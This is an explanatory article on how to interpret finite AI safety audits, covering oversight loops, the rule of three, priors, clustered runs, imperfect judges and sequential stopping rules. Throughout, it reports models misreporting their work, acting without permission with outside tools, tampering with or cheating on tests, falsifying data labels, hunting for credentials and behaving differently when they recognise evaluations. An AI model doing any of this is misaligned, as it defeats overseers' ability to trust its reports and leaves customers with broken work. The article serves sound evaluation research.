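# When to stop testing an AI system, and what passing a finite audit shows about its objective

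## Audits, oversight loops and the four claims a pass might support

An audit of an AI system tests the system's behaviour on a finite set of cases and ends in a verdict. Developers audit their systems before release, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own audits. Testing is necessary because modern AI systems are trained rather than programmed line by line. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well, and no one can yet tell from those parameters what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. So people test the system, change it where it misbehaves, and test it again.

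Testers stop at some point, and the system will go on to meet far more situations than they tried. They therefore need to know whether the evidence was enough to end the testing and what a clean result justifies believing. Both questions are older than AI. Statisticians ask when a trial may end, and software engineers ask when a program has been tested enough. An AI system, however, may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

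### The oversight loop

An oversight loop is the cycle of testing a system, repairing what failed and testing again until a stopping rule ends it. Each step involves a choice that limits what the final result can show. Most of the real examples here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released on 3 September 2026.

1. Choose the cases, which together form the audit set. OpenAI built one audit set from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking exercises. It built another from 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent.
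2. Run the system on them. Someone has to decide which tools it gets, how long it may reason and whether the usual safeguards are on. OpenAI ran the hacking exercises with cyber safeguards off. For the staff tasks, a second AI model simulated the tools' replies.
3. Judge each output. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. On the staff tasks a monitor model graded severity from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to.
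4. Repair. A repair is any change that developers make to the system because it failed a test: more training, a new instruction, an added filter.
5. Retest. OpenAI replays jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) from earlier testing periods, and also runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers.
6. Stop, or return to step 4. The stopping rule says when testing ends and with what verdict.

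A system passes when it meets the audit's criterion. The simplest criterion is no failure on any case, and "pass" means that from here on unless the context indicates otherwise. A developer may repeat the loop several times for one model, with a separate verdict at each stage. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use a model, and the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

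### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Developers rarely hold back a release publicly because of an audit. OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report. Zeff (2026) gives the most detailed account of the tests in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for which the Wall Street Journal interviewed Jain. The model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Beaumont describes the decision as a delay, but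 Zeff describes it as a cancellation, as does Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 17 November 2026). According to the highlights of the card in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the September release, on most alignment evaluations. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

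These statements establish a poor result in September and a release in November, but not that the failed model completed the loop by being repaired, retested and passed. The one repair among the highlights concerns jailbreaks, where OpenAI adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after seeing its resistance slip. OpenAI also disclosed a loss of honesty in reporting and released the model anyway, so the November decision cannot have rested on a rule that any such loss blocks a release. Presumably the size of the loss mattered, or other considerations outweighed it.

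### A coding agent and 300 scenarios

The logic is easier to follow in an invented case that is simpler than OpenAI's. A company sells a coding agent. The customer gives it a code repository, a description of the change wanted and a suite of automated tests, and the job counts as done when the tests pass. The agent could cheat by tampering, which here means altering, deleting or bypassing a test so that unfinished work passes.

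An auditor writes 300 scenarios, each with its own repository, task and tests. The agent runs once in each. A judge reads the log of every run and marks it as tampering or not. The judge finds no tampering in any of the 300 runs, so the agent passes.

The worry behind the example is realistic. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra against, cheated on software tests more than any model before it.

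The company might now want to assert any of four things:

1. The record claim: the agent did not tamper in these 300 scenarios.
2. The rate claim: on tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution, here the tasks that customers will send, the agent tampers in fewer than 1%.
3. The failure-mode claim: no group of related tasks that makes up at least 0.2% of that distribution has the agent tampering more than half the time.
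4. The objective claim: the agent's choices aim at the working software the customer asked for, including in situations nobody has tested.

Suppose every one of the 300 scenarios has an honest solution. In customers' real work, 4% of tasks come with a faulty test that no correct program can pass, and the agent rewrites the test in half of those. It therefore tampers in 2% of tasks, twice the bound, so the rate claim is false even though the record claim is true. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's clean record on one set of hacking exercises was a poor guide to its behavior on another. In the ExploitGym exercises, OpenAI had planted honeypots, meaning vulnerable systems outside the assigned task that held a shortcut to the answer, and the model attacked none of them. UK AISI also gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When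 the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions outside its task, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count was 2 of 500. The model often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and UK AISI could not yet tell how far that affected its actions.

Now suppose the agent behaves well except when it moves data from one database to another. These jobs make up 0.5% of tasks, and it tampers in 90% of them. Its overall rate is 0.45%, well below the bound, so the rate claim holds even though the failure-mode claim is false. At 100,000 tasks a month, that means 450 bad jobs, all for customers moving data between databases. OpenAI's simulation on staff tasks is a milder example of how an overall rate can obscure a change in one category. Lower-severity flags fell from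 19.46% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.62% with GPT-6 Astra, while flags for hunting for credentials became more frequent.

For the last step, suppose the agent aims at a passing result and cares about working software only as a means to it. Every customer's system rejects any job that touches the test files, and the audit copies that arrangement. Tampering can't produce a passing result, so the agent does the work in every kind of task that customers send. The failure-mode claim is therefore true, even though the objective claim is false. When the company later launches a service in which the agent also maintains the tests, the agent starts tampering, although nothing inside it has changed.

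Behaviour is what a system does in a given situation, and a log can record it. An objective is a hypothesis about what the system's choices aim at, and it has implications for situations outside the log. Different objectives can produce the same log. Audit vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. The word "deception", for instance, suggests intent, but OpenAI's coding-deception evaluation of GPT-6 Astra measures behaviour by counting misleading statements in final messages, such as false reports of completed actions.

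Each of the four claims goes further beyond the 300 runs than the one before it, but the later claims do not imply the earlier ones. For example, an agent with exactly the intended objective can still delete a test file by mistake. An agent that tampers in 2% of tasks of every kind has no failure mode by the definition above, but it exceeds the 1% bound.

### Sampling and searching

Auditors can draw cases at random from a population of tasks or search for cases that expose problems, and the two methods can produce very different results. On the adversarially chosen hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort. On the 54,218 staff tasks, it drew 73 flags at severity 3 or above, or 0.135%. (GPT-6 Astra drew 34, or 0.063%.) Sol's two rates do not conflict, because they measure different things.

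Random sampling supports a claim about a rate only for the population sampled. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives an earlier OpenAI figure of about 0.25% for the same model, nearly twice the later one. Both figures cover employees' coding tasks and use the same description of what counts as serious. Between the two, OpenAI raised the number of misbehaviour categories it tracked from 6 to 11, and it noted signs that the conversations themselves had shifted. The company also warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users. The use distribution, which is the mix of situations that arise in deployment and how often each occurs, matters to the coding agent's customers. Any sample drawn from elsewhere needs an argument connecting it to that distribution.

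Searching finds failures that random sampling would take very long to hit, but its hit rate is almost no guide to how often those failures occur in use. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how good the search was. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, attacked the honeypots more than half the time, so they can catch at least one kind of misbehaving model. That makes GPT-6 Astra's zero stronger evidence than a zero from honeypots that had never caught anything. The honeypots might still miss a model that misbehaves in other ways or recognises the trap.

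### False passes, false alarms and odds

An audit can give a false pass, by clearing a system that has the defect in question, or a false alarm, by failing a system that does not. Detection power is the probability that the audit fails a system that has the defect, so the chance of a false pass for such a system is one minus the detection power.

A strict criterion easily produces false alarms. If the judge wrongly reports tampering in 0.5% of honest runs, an agent that never tampers still has a 78% chance of at least one report in 300 scenarios (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). Judges do make such errors. OpenAI says its monitor's top severity level has only ever fired as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor. The auditor can have people recheck every reported failure, but they won't find tampering the judge missed unless they also recheck runs the judge marked clean.

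Bayes' rule gives the effect of a verdict on belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probability of "no defect" with that of "defect" before the audit. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if there is no defect, divided by its probability if there is one. Suppose that 80 of every 100 agents of this kind are clean, so the prior odds are 4 to 1, and that the audit has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection power of 70%. A clean agent then passes with probability 0.9 and a defective one with probability 0.3, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds to 12 to 1. The counts agree, since 72 clean agents and 6 defective ones pass. Of the 22 that fail, 14 have the defect and 8 do not.

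The 30% chance that a defective agent passes is different from the chance that an agent which passed is defective, which is 6 in 78, or about 8%. People often confuse the two. The second figure depends on the prior odds, on which reasonable people may disagree, while the likelihood ratio depends on the audit.

If detection power drops to 10%, perhaps because defective agents recognise the test and behave, a pass has the same probability (0.9) under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a clean record leaves the odds unchanged. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and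 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the three-day testing period, Apollo judged that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Statisticians would describe the coding-agent audit as a hypothesis test with four parts. The evidence is the 300 judged runs. The decision rule is to pass the agent if no run shows tampering. The model is the set of assumptions connecting the runs to the claim, namely that the scenarios are independent random draws from the use distribution, the judge is accurate, and the agent acts in the audit as it would for a customer. The tolerance sets how bad an agent must be to count as defective and how often the audit may pass such an agent.

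In symbols, let p be the agent's failure rate on the use distribution, p₀ the lowest rate that counts as a defect, and δ the largest acceptable chance of a false pass. The audit must satisfy

P(pass | p) ≤ δ for every p ≥ p₀.

The auditor presumes that the agent is defective and gives up that presumption only on evidence that a defective agent would seldom produce. Presuming the agent safe would make audits trivially easy to pass, since five clean scenarios do not refute the hypothesis that an agent is safe. Under the stricter presumption, the auditor can calculate how many clean scenarios are needed. The statistical model behind that calculation is usually more doubtful than the arithmetic, because it assumes that scenarios are drawn at random, and hand-written scenarios are not, however many the auditor writes.

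Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra gives the decision and the general character of the evidence, but no number for the tolerance it calls "the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Whoever makes it, an outsider who does not know the tolerance cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or a different one.

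## What zero failures say about the failure rate

The company selling the coding agent wants to use a clean record over 300 scenarios to support the rate claim, that the agent tampers in fewer than 1% of customers' tasks. For now, we assume that the conditions of the hypothesis test hold: the scenarios are independent random draws, the judge is accurate, and the agent acts as it would for a customer. We also assume that the auditor fixed the number of scenarios in advance, because other methods are needed if the auditor looks at results during testing and then chooses when to stop.

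### The rule of three

An agent with failure rate p gets through one case cleanly with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n independent cases with probability

P(pass | p) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that tampers in 2% of tasks would pass the 300 scenarios about once in 430 audits. At 1% it would pass 4.9% of the time, and at 0.1% it would pass 74% of the time. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

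p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n test cases produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 cases without a failure, the bound is about 1%. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many cases, so 0.1% needs about 3,000 and 0.01% about 30,000. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound for 300 cases rises to about 1.5%. A single failure in the 300 would raise the 95% bound to about 1.6%.

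The 95% describes how reliably the method avoids false claims, which is different from a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below 1%. If the agent's true rate is 1% or more, the audit has at most a 5% chance of finding no failures and so leading the auditor to a false claim. If all of a developer's agents tampered in 1.1% of tasks, about 3.6% of them would pass the audit. That is within the method's 5% limit, but the claim would be false for every agent that passed.

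The bound is also a worst case, not an estimate of the failure rate. At 100,000 tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean tampering in 1,000 of them. The clean record is barely compatible with a rate that high and fits a rate of zero better.

### Adding a prior

Calculating a probability for this particular agent's failure rate requires a prior, which describes how likely we consider each possible rate before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Starting from this prior, 300 cases without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%, almost the same bound as the rule of three. Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, this 95% is a degree of belief about the agent, but it depends on the prior.

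The same prior is much less reassuring about future cases. Averaged over all failure rates, the chance that n cases all pass is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/301 for 300 cases and 1/601 for 600. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that the next 300 cases all pass if the first 300 did, which is 301/601, or about 50%. In general, after n passes, the probability that the next m cases all pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300 passes, the next task will go well with probability 99.7%, but the company can be 95% sure only of the next 15, and the chance of a month of 100,000 tasks without tampering is 0.3%.

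These figures are consistent with the 1% bound. An agent with a tampering rate of 0.3%, which is within the bound, has a 59% chance of tampering at least once in 300 tasks.

The uniform prior is arguably far too harsh, since it assigns a 50% chance to the agent tampering in most of its tasks. A more lenient prior might have an average tampering rate of 0.1%, which (for a convenient choice of shape) is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and having already seen 998 clean cases. Passing the audit then raises the chance that the next 300 cases all pass only from 77% to 81%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

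Some priors also reserve a share of belief, θ, for the possibility that the system has no faults at all and will never fail. If A is the average chance that a faulty system passes the audit, then after a pass

P(no faults | pass) = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)A).

If an auditor assigns a 10% probability to no faults and spreads the other 90% uniformly over all failure rates, a faulty agent passes 300 cases with an average probability of 1/301. A clean audit then raises the probability of no faults from 10% to 97%. The chance of a clean month is also 97%, compared with 0.3% under a fully uniform prior. These results depend on what the auditor believes about faulty agents. If they all tamper once in 10,000 tasks, 97% of them pass the audit, and a clean result raises the probability of no faults only from 10% to 10.3%.

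Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, worked out how bad this problem can get. They asked the assessor for only two beliefs, the probability of no faults and the probability that the failure rate exceeds some stated level, then searched for the least favourable prior that fits both. If an assessor puts 50% on no faults and 5% on a rate above 1 in 1,000, ten thousand tests without a failure raise the 50% to only 52.6%, and no amount of further testing raises it meaningfully. In this worst case, the remaining 45% is on rates too close to zero for testing to distinguish from zero.

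Zhao and colleagues consider that prior unreasonable for most assessors. When they restrict the search to smooth, single-peaked distributions (plus the lump at zero), they get 84% after ten thousand failure-free tests and 98% after a hundred thousand. They don't claim that the input numbers are realistic. The 52.6% and 84% figures rest on the same test record and the same two stated beliefs, so the gap between them is a fair measure of how much the unstated beliefs matter.

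A substantial θ seems hard to justify for a coding agent. Zhao and colleagues have in mind software simple enough that its designers had a chance of getting it right, and a large trained model is far more complex. A simple component placed around the model might qualify, such as a lock that makes test files read-only. For such pairs, Zhao and colleagues cite Littlewood and Rushby's result that the chance of both parts failing on a random task is at most the complex part's failure rate times the probability that the simple part is imperfect. With a 1% tampering rate and a 5% chance that the lock has a flaw, the bound is 0.05%. This assumes that the agent tampers at the same rate whether or not the lock is flawed, which would be false for an agent that looks for weak locks and tampers more when it finds one.

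### Ultra-low failure rates

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants encountered the limits of failure-free testing long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical flight-control requirement that the probability of failure be at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with ten thousand copies, and one failure would be weak evidence about the failure rate. By the rule of three, testing would have to run three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

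Developers usually remove bugs as they find them, though, so the failure rate falls with each fix. Reliability growth models extrapolate that fall to predict the final version's failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.00077 as the experimenters removed six bugs. At ten inputs a second, the flight-control requirement is about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. The model predicted that the program would reach that rate after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model saves very little testing time because each remaining bug is rarer than the last, and a tester has to wait for a bug to appear before removing it.

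Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same view, and found that combining different kinds of evidence still often left a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still held to the basic message but explained that they had not set a hard limit on what anyone can demonstrate. People had cited them for such a limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. What is feasible depends on the system, the evidence available, the claim someone wants to support, and the confidence they want in it.

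They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts now mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of correctness could be trusted. This applies even more to AI audits. A developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once. The developer needs about 300,000 clean cases to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, which still allows one bad job a month at 100,000 tasks a month. The computing may be affordable, but someone also has to create 300,000 independent scenarios and a judge that rarely misses tampering.

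### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

Kaur applies this arithmetic to the benchmarks that AI developers use for safety testing, asking how far a clean result should move belief between two specific hypotheses. Under one, the failure rate is elevated, at p. Under the other it is acceptable, at half of p. A clean sheet on n independent cases has a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

in favour of the acceptable rate. For the coding agent's 300 scenarios and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 4.5. That is weaker than the 95% figure might suggest, because an agent with the acceptable rate would itself pass only 22% of the time. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05% the ratio is 1.16, which is nearly worthless.

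Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given budget. This ceiling implies a boundary failure rate, below which even zero failures on the largest benchmark the budget allows can't move the odds by the required factor. With 100,000 cases and a required factor of 2, the boundary is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 cases. The required factor should depend on what is at stake. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100. Reaching it takes 915 cases without a failure if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 cases.

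The more surprising result comes from comparing zero failures with one. The table converts Kaur's figures for a 520-case benchmark, the same size as AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. It shows the factor by which each result multiplies the odds that the failure rate is acceptable rather than elevated. A factor below 1 favours the elevated rate.

| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half) | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
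|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.5% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 0.001% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Zero failures are stronger evidence than one failure at rates above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. Kaur presents this as a defence of benchmarks against critics who think them close to worthless. The defence holds, but a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 cases, so at that rate a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. Only between roughly 0.13% and 0.27% do zero failures support the lower rate more strongly than one failure counts against it. For rare failures, zero failures provide almost no evidence, while one failure still halves the odds of the lower rate.

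A reproduced failure also shows that the system can do the harmful thing, whereas finding no failures gives little evidence either way when the behaviour is rare.

Besides adding cases, testers can get past the boundary by using a test on which safe and unsafe systems behave more differently. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign (a sustained attempt by skilled testers to provoke a failure) that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 9, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark cases when the elevated rate is 0.1%. The 90% has to come from trying the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and the campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. If the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe models, its failure provides no evidence of safety.

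### Many runs, few scenarios

All of these formulas take n to be a number of independent cases, which is often much smaller than the number of runs.

The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest at 0.8%. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios belong to 11 environments and each variant runs five times, so there are at least 125 runs. If a future model never cheated in 125 runs, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4% if we treat each run as an independent case, 11% if we treat each scenario as one, and 24% if we treat each environment as one. Running every scenario 100 times would lower only the first bound.

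The right count depends on how similar the runs within a scenario are. If an agent either always cheats in a given scenario or never does, four of the five runs are redundant. A score of 0.8% could come from a single scenario, with cheating in a fifth of its runs and none in the other 24 scenarios. The result would then depend heavily on whether Gray Swan's researchers happened to write that scenario.

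Damage by AI agents seems to concentrate in this way. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents on business tasks such as reassigning a case or correcting a cost record. One model, mistral-24b, did damage in 26 of 208 runs. All 26 came from 3 of the 20 groups of runs, where each group was one task repeated 8 or more times. The other 17 groups had no damage in 160 runs. An auditor who counted runs from only those 17 groups would have reported a rate below 2%, although the rate across all 20 was 12.5%. The tasks were also repeated too few times to show that any one of them was safe, since the 95% interval for zero damaging runs in 8 reaches 36.9%.

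Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar pattern in refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each with different random seeds and temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the output). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts drew more than one kind of response. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is right for judging an individual prompt. For estimating a rate over many prompts, though, the finding supports spending the budget on new prompts rather than repeats, since more than 70% of prompts got the same kind of response every time.

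Statisticians measure the similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 when they all agree. Kaur gives the standard shortcut, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario, but recommends a beta-binomial model as more principled. That model gives each scenario its own failure rate and lets the rates vary according to a beta distribution. Suppose the coding agent's 300 clean runs had come from 30 scenarios with 10 runs each:

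| Correlation ρ | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.5% |

The shortcut would give 5.5% at ρ = 0.5, so it overcorrects here. The auditor also can't estimate ρ from an audit with no failures, which is a bigger problem. If every run passes, the results are identical within and between scenarios, whatever the correlation is. The auditor has to take a value from tests in which similar systems did fail, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count scenarios instead of runs.

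### Cases that match use

Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment without some assumption linking test cases to use, because the failures may all lie in situations the test almost never samples.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to check this against.

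Even a weak assumption linking the audit to real use can give a useful bound. If no kind of task is more than five times as common in use as in the audit, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in the audit, so a bound of 1% becomes 5%. If the audit leaves out some tasks, the auditor can assume the agent fails on all of them. The 300 scenarios in the earlier example contained no faulty tests, which affect 4% of customers' tasks. Assuming tampering in all of that 4% and in 1% of the rest gives a bound of about 5%. The true rate in that example was 2%, which is above the original bound but below this one. This approach requires the auditor to know which tasks are missing and how common they are. It also requires the agent to treat test cases and real tasks alike, which a system that recognises tests may not do.

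### Judges that miss failures

If the judge catches only a fraction s of tampered runs, zero reports in n independent cases limits s × p, so the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(ns). With 300 cases, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25% if the judge catches 80%, and to 2% if it catches 50%. The correction is small unless the judge is very poor, but s is hard to know.

Recent measurements of how well AI judges detect cheating differ a good deal. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and checked AI judges against human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases. Meta's HackBench, a set of 169 logs of AI agents doing research, is much harder. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that a typical log runs to more than a million characters and has a single cheating command among hundreds of ordinary ones.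 The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed commands and false reports. The task was to locate the exact commands, so the score probably understates how often such a judge would notice that a run contained any cheating.

Judges also disagree with each other. In Larsen's study, two AI judges gave the same label to 89.1% of responses, but they would have agreed on many of those by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection can be unreliable too, and builds tasks with planted shortcuts so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. No judge is needed to detect the planted shortcuts, but one is presumably still needed for other ways of cheating.

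Together, these corrections can raise the bound from 300 clean runs from 1% to about 8% without extreme assumptions. This happens if the audit uses 30 scenarios with 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the judge consistently misses a fifth of the kinds of tampering, and the audit leaves out the 4% of tasks that have faulty tests.

### Zeros without denominators

To apply any of this to a published result, readers need to know how many cases were tested. Zero failures in 30 independent cases allows a failure rate of up to 9.5%, while zero in 3,000 allows up to 0.1%. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer documents found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of cases. None of the nine documents described how the cases depended on each other.

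A failure rate can also use the wrong denominator. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur notes, the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published figures give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw such a response. For users, the relevant rate is the share of responses that are harmful, which can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

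UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, under the more explicit instructions, took malicious actions in 2 of 500 samples. If the samples were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of malicious actions would be about 1.3%. An outsider can't tell whether they were independent without knowing how many distinct challenges the 500 samples came from.

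## Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The bounds from a clean record hold only if the auditor fixes the number of scenarios in advance and runs all of them. Few auditors want to work like that. If the coding agent tampers in three of the first ten scenarios, running the other 290 wastes money. If it tampers once, in scenario 280, the auditor will be tempted to add another hundred scenarios to see whether the record improves. In both cases, the results so far influence when testing ends.

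### Checking after every case

Suppose the auditor wants to rule out a tampering rate of 2% or more, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass. The usual tool is a p-value, which here is the probability that an agent with a 2% rate would produce as few failures as the auditor has seen. After 149 clean scenarios, the p-value drops below 5%. If there has been one failure, it takes 236 scenarios, and each further failure pushes the point back again. Any one of these audits would be sound if the auditor had chosen it beforehand. An auditor who checks after every scenario and stops at the first p-value below 5% gives the agent all of these chances to pass:

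| Scenarios run | Failures so far | Chance that an agent with a 2% rate passes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 236 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 313 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 386 | 3 | 1.4% |

Together these come to 10.7%, more than twice the intended limit, and an auditor who could keep testing forever would eventually pass the agent for certain. The error comes from continuing after a failure until the record looks good again, not from looking at the results. An auditor who rejects the agent at its first failure can look as often as they like, because the agent can then pass only with a record free of failures.

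Testing the results of a clinical trial repeatedly as patients accumulate raises the chance of a false positive. When two treatments are identical, researchers who repeatedly apply a 5% test have an 8% chance of wrongly finding a difference with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with a thousand, according to a table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. One remedy is to plan the tests and make each one stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten tests brings the overall error back to 5%. He also stressed that researchers should fix the number and timing of the tests in the trial protocol.

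Software companies later had the same problem with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on live users. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, found that continuous checking can more than double the error rate within 10,000 samples. They doubted that telling people to stop checking would work, because people check to find real effects sooner. They argued instead for statistics that remain valid however often people look.

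### Wald's test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a method for deciding during testing when to stop. The method, called the sequential probability ratio test, compares two specific failure rates, and testing stops as soon as the results favour one of them strongly enough.

For the coding agent, let the acceptable rate be 0.5% and the unacceptable rate 2%. After s passes and f failures, the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable rate is

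Λ = (0.995/0.98)ˢ × (0.005/0.02)ᶠ.

Each pass multiplies Λ by 1.0153, and each failure divides it by 4. The auditor also chooses two error rates: α, the chance of passing an agent with the unacceptable rate, and β, the chance of failing one with the acceptable rate. The rule has two boundaries:

- pass the agent when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α;
- fail it when Λ drops to β/(1 − α);
- otherwise run another scenario.

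With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. An agent that never fails passes after 194 scenarios. Each failure adds about 91 to the passes required, so an agent with one failure needs 286 passes and an agent with two needs 377. Three failures in the first 82 scenarios are enough to fail the agent. Two failures are never enough, because they divide Λ by only 16, which doesn't bring it down to 1/19.

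An audit that allows no failures needs 149 clean scenarios to rule out the 2% failure rate. Wald's test needs 45 more from a perfect agent, but an agent can fail a scenario and still pass. The zero-failure audit would fail 53% of agents with the acceptable 0.5% rate, while Wald's test would fail about 3% of them.

The fairer comparison is with a fixed audit that has the same two error rates. Such an audit takes about 520 scenarios and allows up to five failures. Wald's test takes about 340 scenarios on average for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time and about 250 for one that fails 2% of the time. Savings of this size are typical. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives an example in which the best fixed test needs 280 flips to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, while Wald's test needs about 139. No other sequential test with error rates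 as low takes fewer cases on average at either of the two rates it is designed to distinguish.

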